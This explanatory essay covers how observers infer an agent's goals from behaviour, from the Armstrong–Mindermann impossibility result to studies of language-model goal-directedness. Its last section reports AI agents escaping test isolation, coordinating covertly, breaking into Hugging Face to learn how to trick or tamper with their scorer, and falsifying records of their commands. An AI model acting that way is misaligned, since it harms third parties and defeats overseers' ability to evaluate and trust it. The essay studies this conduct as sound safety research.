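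To distinguish a movement meant to signal a goal from one meant to hide it, the observer can compare how inefficient the movement is for each possible goal. The office robot's detour was much less efficient for mail than for coffee, so it would be a reasonable way to signal coffee and a poor way to hide it. But the observer can't use this comparison to detect a robot that deliberately signals the wrong errand.

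Three of the four explanations treat the agent as rational. If the movement is the goal, the agent achieves it perfectly. An agent that communicates or conceals moves less efficiently than it could in order to influence what the observer believes. Masters and colleagues classify loitering as "non-rational", but someone who suspects a loiterer of waiting for a chance to damage a scanner is treating its behaviour as part of a plan. Discounting a quirk comes closer to abandoning the assumption of rationality, because the observer doesn't need a reason for the quirk, though she still expects everything else the agent does to be efficient.

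Only two of the 102 people who saw Tim in the empty space said that he had no intention. The experiment made this answer unlikely, though, because Tim had eyes and a human name, and the question asked what his intention was. Even when Tim was asleep and a machine was pushing him around, 27 of 30 people said his goal was to sleep.

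## Whether behaviour alone can reveal the goals of an irrational agent

The people who watched Tim disagreed about what he wanted, but nearly all of them assumed that his movements had something to do with it. Suppose an observer doesn't assume even that, and has no opinion about whether the agent is more likely to be brilliant, hopeless or perverse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that she can't work out what the agent wants from its behaviour, however long she watches. They also argued that preferring simple explanations wouldn't help her.

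### Two unknowns and one observation

Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much the agent wants to take it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. All of the agent's intelligence and mistakes are in the planner.

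In the easiest case for the observer, she knows the agent's policy and environment perfectly, so she can predict everything it will do. She still can't separate the planner from the reward function, because she sees only what they produce together. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell which two numbers they are.

Imagine a robot that is always in one of two rooms, the pharmacy or the laboratory. Every minute it either stays or moves to the other room. An observer finds that the robot always leaves the laboratory and always stays in the pharmacy. Here are three explanations.

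| Explanation | Reward per minute in the pharmacy | Reward per minute in the laboratory | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Does whatever brings the most reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Does whatever brings the least reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes to the pharmacy and stays there, whatever the rewards are |

All three explanations fit the robot's behaviour perfectly. The perverse robot would rather be in the laboratory but always makes the worst possible choice. Moving it to another building wouldn't reveal this, because in any building, minimising a reward is the same as maximising its negative.

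Suppose the robot has one of three reward functions, under which it prefers the pharmacy, prefers the laboratory or has no preference. It can stay or move in each room, so there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible planners. Whichever reward function the robot has, 16 of the 64 planners would produce the behaviour the observer saw. If she considers all 64 equally likely, watching the robot will not change her beliefs about what it wants.

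The general theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy will do. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(policy | reward) = sum over planners of [P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner)]

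and an observer with no prior over planners can't calculate it.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from two milder ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent should do, so the observer doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards. A rational agent may behave the same way under two different goals in one environment, but the observer can tell the goals apart by watching it in enough other environments. When the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, even watching it in every environment may not reveal its goal.

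The explanations have different consequences for someone trying to help the robot. Suppose a helper decides where the robot spends the next 10 minutes. Keeping it in the pharmacy is ideal if the robot is rational. If it is perverse, this is the worst choice, because it loses 10 minutes in the room it prefers. If the helper divides the time equally, the robot loses 5 minutes at most. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that generalises this. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half as large as the loss from the worst possible mistake.

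They also describe a more familiar case, in which someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Her purchases are the same whether she now wants the product and is acting rationally, or her wishes haven't changed and the advertisement has made her act against them.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often follow Occam's razor and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of it. An observer can turn this into a prior by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program.

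Their argument that this fails has four steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can also generate the policy. The program needs only one more short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a complete explanation. One way is to add that the agent wants nothing and follows this policy regardless. Another is to say that it gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, so it wants to do exactly what it does.
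3. These empty explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation that fits.
4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little code, so every explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.

Even when the shortest description of an agent involves a planner and a goal, the empty explanation, in which the agent wants nothing, can be almost as short. For example, the easiest way to describe a chess program's moves may be to say that it searches for ways to reach checkmate. The empty explanation can include this whole description, with a few words added to say that the program wants nothing and just happens to move like a player who wants checkmate.

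The proof depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the program for the correct explanation is the single symbol 0 and the programs for all other explanations are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but they argue that any reasonable one should meet this condition.

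"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the empty ones. The evidence it gives is mostly about how complicated human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A sensible explanation would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people gave conflicting answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation may therefore contain information about whoever is judging the agent, which isn't in the agent's policy.

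If the sensible explanation took 30 more bits to describe than an empty one, it would start with odds of about a billion to one against it. But the problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple, so the observer would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann also found that empty explanations still do well when the measure of complexity includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the standard empty explanations, but they expect that other empty explanations could meet this requirement.

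### What an interpreter has to assume

Philosophers had already encountered a similar problem with language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asks how someone could understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know. Which sentences a speaker accepts as true depends on both what they mean and what he believes. Suppose he says a word whenever it rains. The interpreter could decide that the word means "rain", or that it means "sunshine" and he always mistakes rain for sunshine.

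Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter chooses meanings that make the speaker mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He argues that interpreters need this principle because, if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, they have no reason to think it has beliefs at all.

Charity rules out the perverse robot, which makes the wrong choice every minute. But if the observer applies charity simply by counting mistakes, it doesn't rule out the empty explanations. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, an agent that wants nothing can't lose anything by choosing badly, and an agent that wants to do exactly what it does never fails, so both are perfectly rational by this measure.

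Richard Grandy proposed a different principle, the principle of humanity, in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). An interpreter who follows it looks for beliefs and desires that are related to each other and to the world in much the way her own are. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man who really is drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity would favour attributing to Paul a true belief about the man in the garden. One who follows the principle of humanity would favour attributing to him a false belief about the man in front of him, because anyone could have made that mistake.

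An observer following Grandy's principle of humanity would reject all the strange robots, because nobody she knows always chooses what they like least, or cares only about carrying out a particular list of movements. The principle would also help the nurse choose between faulty maps. She can easily understand how a map could leave out recent building work, but not how it could show a door that never existed. However, her own mistakes may be a poor guide to a robot's, since robots can fail in ways that people don't.

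Dennett, whose principle of rationality Baker and colleagues adopted, also considered what happens when an agent stops behaving rationally. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), he describes several ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and will choose a good move, while someone who takes the design stance uses knowledge of how its program works. When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people first change their minds about what the agent knows or wants. If their predictions keep failing, they may abandon the intentional stance and look for regularities in how the agent responds. Dennett thinks people sometimes adopt this attitude towards the insane.

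If the nurse stopped asking why the robot preferred the passage and asked which sensor had failed, she might predict its next trip very well, but she would no longer be explaining its behaviour by a goal. To make that prediction, she would need to know something about how the robot was built or have a long record of what it had done.

Stephen Stich objected in "Dennett on Intentional Systems" (1981) that people still attribute beliefs and desires to someone who is irrational. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A student starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People would say that the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged how long the paper would take, not that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

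According to Stich, people can describe others in this way because they use themselves as the standard of comparison, which is close to Grandy's view. His objection is a good one against the view that only a fully rational agent can have goals. But it doesn't show that behaviour is enough to reveal those goals, because "this person is like me" is also an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue similarly that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible thing to want.

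### Stating the assumptions

One response to the impossibility result is to make such assumptions explicit. Suppose the observer of the two-room robot thinks it equally likely to prefer either room. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that it is trying to maximise its reward and a 10% chance that it is trying to minimise it. When the robot settles in the pharmacy, she becomes 90% sure that this is the room it prefers. She will still be 90% sure after watching for another year, because that figure comes from her initial assumption about what the robot is trying to do with its reward, which its behaviour cannot test.

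Noisy rationality and models of particular mistakes are examples of normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong because it leaves out systematic bias. They want a weaker assumption that still excludes the empty and reversed explanations, but they don't say exactly what it should be.

An agent's statements about its goals are also behaviour, and a complete policy covers everything the agent would say. If the robot said it liked the pharmacy, this would help only an observer who assumed it was honest and knew its own preferences. Even people don't always report their values reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change their answers.

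Researchers can also try to make an assumption about the agent true. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), teaching people about a particular model of preferences moved the preferences they expressed towards that model. This should make their choices easier to interpret, but it works only if the agent is willing to learn, and the teaching might also change what people want.

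### Looking inside the agent

Two agents that behave identically may work differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the player with the better hand will win the money.

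In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. Her decision doesn't reveal which. Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine reading the algorithm she is following. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the algorithm would know what she wanted.

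This assumes that the parts of the algorithm mean what their names suggest. In their example, a variable called "P_win" represents the probability that Alice will win. A brain has no such labels, so someone would first have to work out which of its states represent winning, which is also a problem of interpretation. They also acknowledge that, in practice, someone could learn a lot about Alice by watching what she did when she knew Bob's hand, though the observer would be relying on many normative assumptions about how people behave.

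### Learning an agent's mistakes from known goals

If the observer knows what the agent wanted on some occasions, she may be able to use these to learn how it plans. Suppose she learns that the two-room robot, which has 64 possible planners, preferred the pharmacy on Monday, when it settled there. Only 16 planners fit this. On Tuesday the robot settles in the pharmacy again, but its preference may have changed and she doesn't know what it is. All 16 remaining planners would settle there if the robot still preferred the pharmacy, but only 4 would if it preferred the laboratory, and 4 if it had no preference. If she started Tuesday with equal probabilities for the three possible preferences, she is now 67% sure that it prefers the pharmacy. If she had also seen it settle in the laboratory on a day when she knew it preferred that room, she would be 80% sure.

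This calculation assumes that the robot plans the same way every day. It also assumes that she knew what the robot wanted on Monday, which she can't have learned from its behaviour alone.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares had a positive or negative reward. The twelve agents were an optimal one, a short-sighted one, one that gave in to temptation, one that avoided it, two that misjudged how likely their actions were to go wrong, and a noisy version of each. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning in 7,000 mazes where they knew the rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000.

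They scored each method by planning optimally for its inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan achieved. The table gives average scores, calculated from their results, for agents with and without noise.

| How the method modelled the agent's planning | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumed optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
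| Network that assumed noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that started from optimal planning, then learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learned without known rewards or a starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning program that assumed near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning from known rewards was the best method on average, but only because it did so well with noisy agents. For the other six agents, five of which were biased, it was no better than assuming that the agent was optimal. An exact planning program did better than both methods on these six, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance much more than learning the biases helped. All the agents were simulated, and the researchers suggest that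 real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would make learning harder.

Like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, the method with no known rewards had no starting assumption, and it failed almost completely to infer the agents' goals. (Its printed score is 2.6% for all twelve agents, which is odd and may be an error.) However, a model can predict an agent's actions well while being almost completely wrong about its goals. For the agents whose results could be compared, this method was the best at predicting actions in new mazes with the same rewards. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 62% for the method that had learned from known rewards.

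Researchers still judge inferred preferences by how well they predict choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), language models were supposed to act on preferences that the researchers had chosen. A program that inferred the models' preferences and imperfections together generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed they acted optimally on the chosen preferences. It also did better than one that kept those preferences and allowed only for imprecise choices. This is evidence that the models were not just pursuing the chosen preferences with some noise. But the mazes are a reason to be cautious about treating the inferred preferences as the real ones.

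The known goals need not be very specific. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier research that estimated people's driving skill from the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Any assumptions an observer makes will probably be slightly wrong. Several researchers have studied how much this matters for inverse reinforcement learning.

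In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the rationality model an observer with unlimited data can tolerate. They found that she can tolerate none if she assumes optimal behaviour, but some if she assumes noisy rationality. In the second case, if the agent sometimes takes every available action but takes the best ones most often, she will infer a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, even if the agent's choices don't follow the noisy-rationality formula. She may still be wrong about which of two inferior policies is better. To be sure of ranking all policies correctly, she can be wrong only about β.

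A wrong β does no harm in Skalse and Abate's setting because their observer knows the exact probability of every action in every situation and can make the rewards as large or small as she likes. If her β is twice the true value, she will infer rewards half their true size, which doesn't affect their order. The nurse's confidence in the pharmacy ranged from 50% to 99.7% depending on β because the nurse saw only one trip, and the lengths of the routes fixed the penalties for taking them.

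The guarantee also requires the true β to be the same in every situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with context when training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Choices likely to reflect a bias would then have less influence on the inferred reward function.

Other errors are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, and a score of 0.5 means they have almost nothing in common. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the agent's discount factor, which determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, she can't be sure the difference between the reward function she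 infers and the agent's actual one will be below 0.5. The same is true if she is slightly wrong about what the agent's actions do.

The two-room robot shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each minute in the pharmacy, and its discount factor is 0.98, but the observer thinks it is 0.99. She could add to the reward function a bonus of 990 for every minute that ends in the laboratory and a penalty of 1,000 for every minute that begins there. This wouldn't change what she expects the robot to do, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus, so she values it at 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, which cancels the bonus exactly. With the true discount factor, the penalty is worth only 980, so each minute that ends in the laboratory brings a net gain of 10, and a robot with this reward function would want to stay there.

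She has no reason to add these enormous rewards, but the robot's behaviour provides no evidence against them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is included.

Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny changes in an agent's behaviour can mislead an observer. Suppose a noisily rational agent with β at 1 chooses between two rooms, a pharmacy and a laboratory, and its reward for the pharmacy is 0.01 higher. It will choose the pharmacy 50.25% of the time. If the observer's estimate of that percentage is too low by about half a percentage point, she will infer that the agent prefers the laboratory as strongly as it really prefers the pharmacy. The mistake matters little here, because the agent hardly cares which room it gets. But Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it treats the mistake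 as a complete reversal. They acknowledge that weaker guarantees might be possible with other measures.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small errors in the observer's model of the agent can make the inferred reward very wrong. For any set of observed actions in a task with a continuous range of actions, they could construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but has a very different reward function from the one the observer infers. However, they had to design the agent's bias around the particular actions the observer saw, and they consider such a bias unlikely in practice.

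They then proved that, under certain conditions, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the agent:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the agent's real and assumed behaviour

Divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The constant c comes from the main condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if increasing a reward makes an action less attractive to the agent, increasing the reward further doesn't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but they argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

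Hong and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the divergence caused by an error in the discount factor, and this limit shrinks in proportion to the error. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found no guarantee for the same kind of error. The results differ mainly because the observer is trying to infer different things. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the equivalent alternatives that caused the problem in the two-room example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because under it a tiny reward function and its opposite are close together.

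The limit can also be very loose. With four possible actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a divergence of 400. A perfectly predictable agent has a divergence of only 1.4 from an observer's model that picks among the four actions at random.

The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated agents that were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events or were still learning the task. In each case, a small error in the model of the agent led to only a small error in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal play would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the model more like the real players, its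 estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

These tests were easy because the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad. The "real" players were also simulated by a program that the researchers had trained to imitate all 10 people together. The results support improving models of people when there are few possible goals and the observer knows what kind of goal to expect. They provide little evidence about observers who have to consider every possible reward function.

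### Impossible or merely fragile

Armstrong and Mindermann's result would hold even if the observer had perfect data and reasoned without error. She cannot determine from any amount of behaviour whether an agent is maximising a reward or irrationally minimising its opposite, so she has to rule one of them out by assumption or use some other kind of evidence. An error in the discount factor can also persist despite unlimited observation, but she could correct it if she learned the true value from another source, and it may do no harm if she has good reason to consider only a few goals.

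The nurse is considering only two possible goals for the robot, each a single delivery. Skalse and Abate note that if an agent gets a reward for only one kind of step, such as arriving at a particular room, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. She therefore has little reason to worry about getting the discount factor wrong, as in the 990-and-1,000 case. She is more likely to be wrong about how careful the robot is or what is on its map, and an engineer could correct her on both.

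She also assumes that the robot tries to reach its delivery destinations. She could confirm this by asking the engineer or checking its delivery orders. But if she could only observe its movements, a robot that wanted to avoid the pharmacy but always did the opposite of what it wanted would look exactly like one that was trying to get there.

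## Language-model agents: an unexpected goal or no stable goal

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The agent's goals, if it has any, come from training, so its developers have nobody to ask what they are, whereas the nurse could ask an engineer what her robot was for. When the agent does something unexpected, its developers have to decide whether it was pursuing a goal they hadn't foreseen, made a mistake or had no consistent aim. Unlike the nurse, they can test the agent's abilities separately, give it the same task many times and read the reasoning it writes before acting.

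### Unable or not trying

An agent that does a task badly may lack the necessary ability or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They calculate it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the agent's abilities allow − random performance)

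An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the agent does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

In one task, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. With five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5. Suppose two agents both build towers that average 16 centimetres. The first measures blocks too inaccurately to do better, so it scores 1. The second measures well enough to average 17 but leaves some of that ability unused, so it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

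To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. An agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. If it measures a 9-centimetre block and a 10-centimetre block once each, it will get their order wrong about 23 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent if it measures each nine times. The researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

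Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tower task was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were higher than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them.

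Another task required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while the software sometimes replaced their actions with random ones. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when told what to build, but on the full task they did no better than the other models. They therefore scored lower for goal-directedness than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also made mistakes but did about as well as their abilities allowed.

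Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The encouragement is unlikely to have taught it to measure blocks, so this is further evidence that it hadn't been using its full ability. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated best.

The method relies on models trying harder on the small tests than on the full task. A model that made equally little effort on both would look incapable. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to the goal it was given. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. The model would then be balancing the given goal against another one, which the score would not identify.

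### Consistent and varying errors

Running the same task many times provides a different kind of evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. They divide a model's error into a consistent part, the bias, and a varying part, the variance:

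error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose three hospital robots are each meant to stop at the pharmacy door. A robot's error is the average squared distance between the door and the places where it stops. Its bias is the distance between the door and its average stopping place, and its variance measures how widely its stopping places are spread around that average.

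| Where the robot stops | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 metres past the door | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 or 6 metres past it, equally often | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 metres before or past it, equally often | 16 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, where a model gives each answer a probability, Hägele and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

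bias² = KL(correct answer, average prediction)

variance = average of KL(average prediction, individual prediction)

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

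Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning was more incoherent. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than usual were still more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones. But when the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Length may therefore be more a symptom of incoherence than a cause, since a model whose reasoning has become incoherent may take longer to reach an answer.

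Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on a test of general knowledge. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

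They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduces the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

### A varying agent may still have a goal

Error-incoherence measures how results vary around the developers' target, not how well they fit a goal of the agent's own. The last robot in the table may have the stable goal of staying exactly 4 metres from the door, even though its error-incoherence is 100 per cent. The first has an error-incoherence of zero, but it may be trying to reach the door with a faulty distance sensor.

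Error-incoherence can also rise as an agent gets better at a task. For programming problems, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automated tests a model's code passed. If the code passes a particular test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. A model that passes a test nine times out of ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent on that test, compared with 10 per cent for a model that passes once in ten.

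Suppose an agent does what its developers want in 99 runs and competently pursues a different goal in the hundredth. If the developers score each run as a pass or a fail, the agent's error-incoherence will be 99 per cent, even though its behaviour within the failed run may be fully coherent. High error-incoherence is therefore poor evidence that an agent never pursues an unwanted goal. This doesn't explain away the finding about longer reasoning, because the longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate.

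Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models had been trained toward the wrong goal. If they had been, the researchers would expect the resulting bias to dominate as models became more capable and their other errors shrank. The results are therefore better evidence of how models fail to reach intended goals than of how often they acquire unintended ones.

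Some of their safety questions had no single right answer. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. For these open-ended questions, they converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the lists were spread. But a model could give many different reasons for the same preference. A developer who saw only the spread and fell back on something like M0 would miss whatever the responses had in common.

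### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

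Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the more obvious explanation, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

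Part of the evidence is what the agents already knew. Within hours of first exchanging messages, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task, and many were confident that their own task was impossible. They had little use for more answers. But they believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail them unless they had used the specified weakness. Learning how the scorer worked might let them fool it.

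The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had. An observer who assumed that the agents knew this would see the attack as a huge waste of effort for agents that wanted to pass, and might conclude that they wanted something else. Once the observer takes the false belief into account, the attack makes sense as a way to get a passing score.

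The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and accounts. The first explanation was therefore partly right, at least for some agents.

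This conclusion covers why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not what they ultimately wanted. Most of what they did fits the goal of getting a passing score, which is an expected goal for agents taking a test, although their instructions ruled out the methods they used. But some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to give the others information, and METR reports a general inclination to help "peers". Another agent cancelled such an experiment after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent to its own task. The agents may also have taken each other's requests as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

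METR acknowledges that its findings are uncertain. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These AI agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made those agents' motives look more innocent than they were.

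The investigators also had no access to the internal research model behind the other 95 per cent, so they couldn't test how it behaved in different circumstances. With access, they could, for example, have told agents that the scorer checked only the flag. An agent that wanted a passing score should then have submitted its flag and stopped, while one that wanted access to other companies' computers should have carried on. Something similar happened by chance when one of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between it and their tasks, but the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

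### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent looking through private data on Hugging Face might behave the same way whether it wanted solutions or information about the scorer. Its written reasoning can help an observer tell which it wanted. Suppose she considers the two aims equally likely, and the agent writes that it wants to understand the scorer. If an agent with that aim is nine times as likely to write this as one that wants solutions, she should be 90 per cent sure that it is telling the truth. If both are equally likely to write it, her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. She therefore needs to know how an agent's aims affect what it writes. Since writing is also behaviour, the impossibility result applies to it too.

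The connection between a language model's written reasoning and its actions may not always be close. A model produces its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the process that led to the action. The model may leave out the real reason, or give a plausible one for something it would have done anyway. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning included the need for more measurements, but not the reason it stopped taking them. Training can also weaken the connection. If developers penalise a model whenever it writes about cheating, it may learn to stop mentioning its plans without giving them up.

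The Hugging Face agents had a motive for falsifying evidence. At least 96 of the records METR examined, about 7 per cent, contained false accounts of what an agent's commands had done, although all the examples METR found were small tests. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read it. METR doesn't know why, but suggests the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer seeing their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it.

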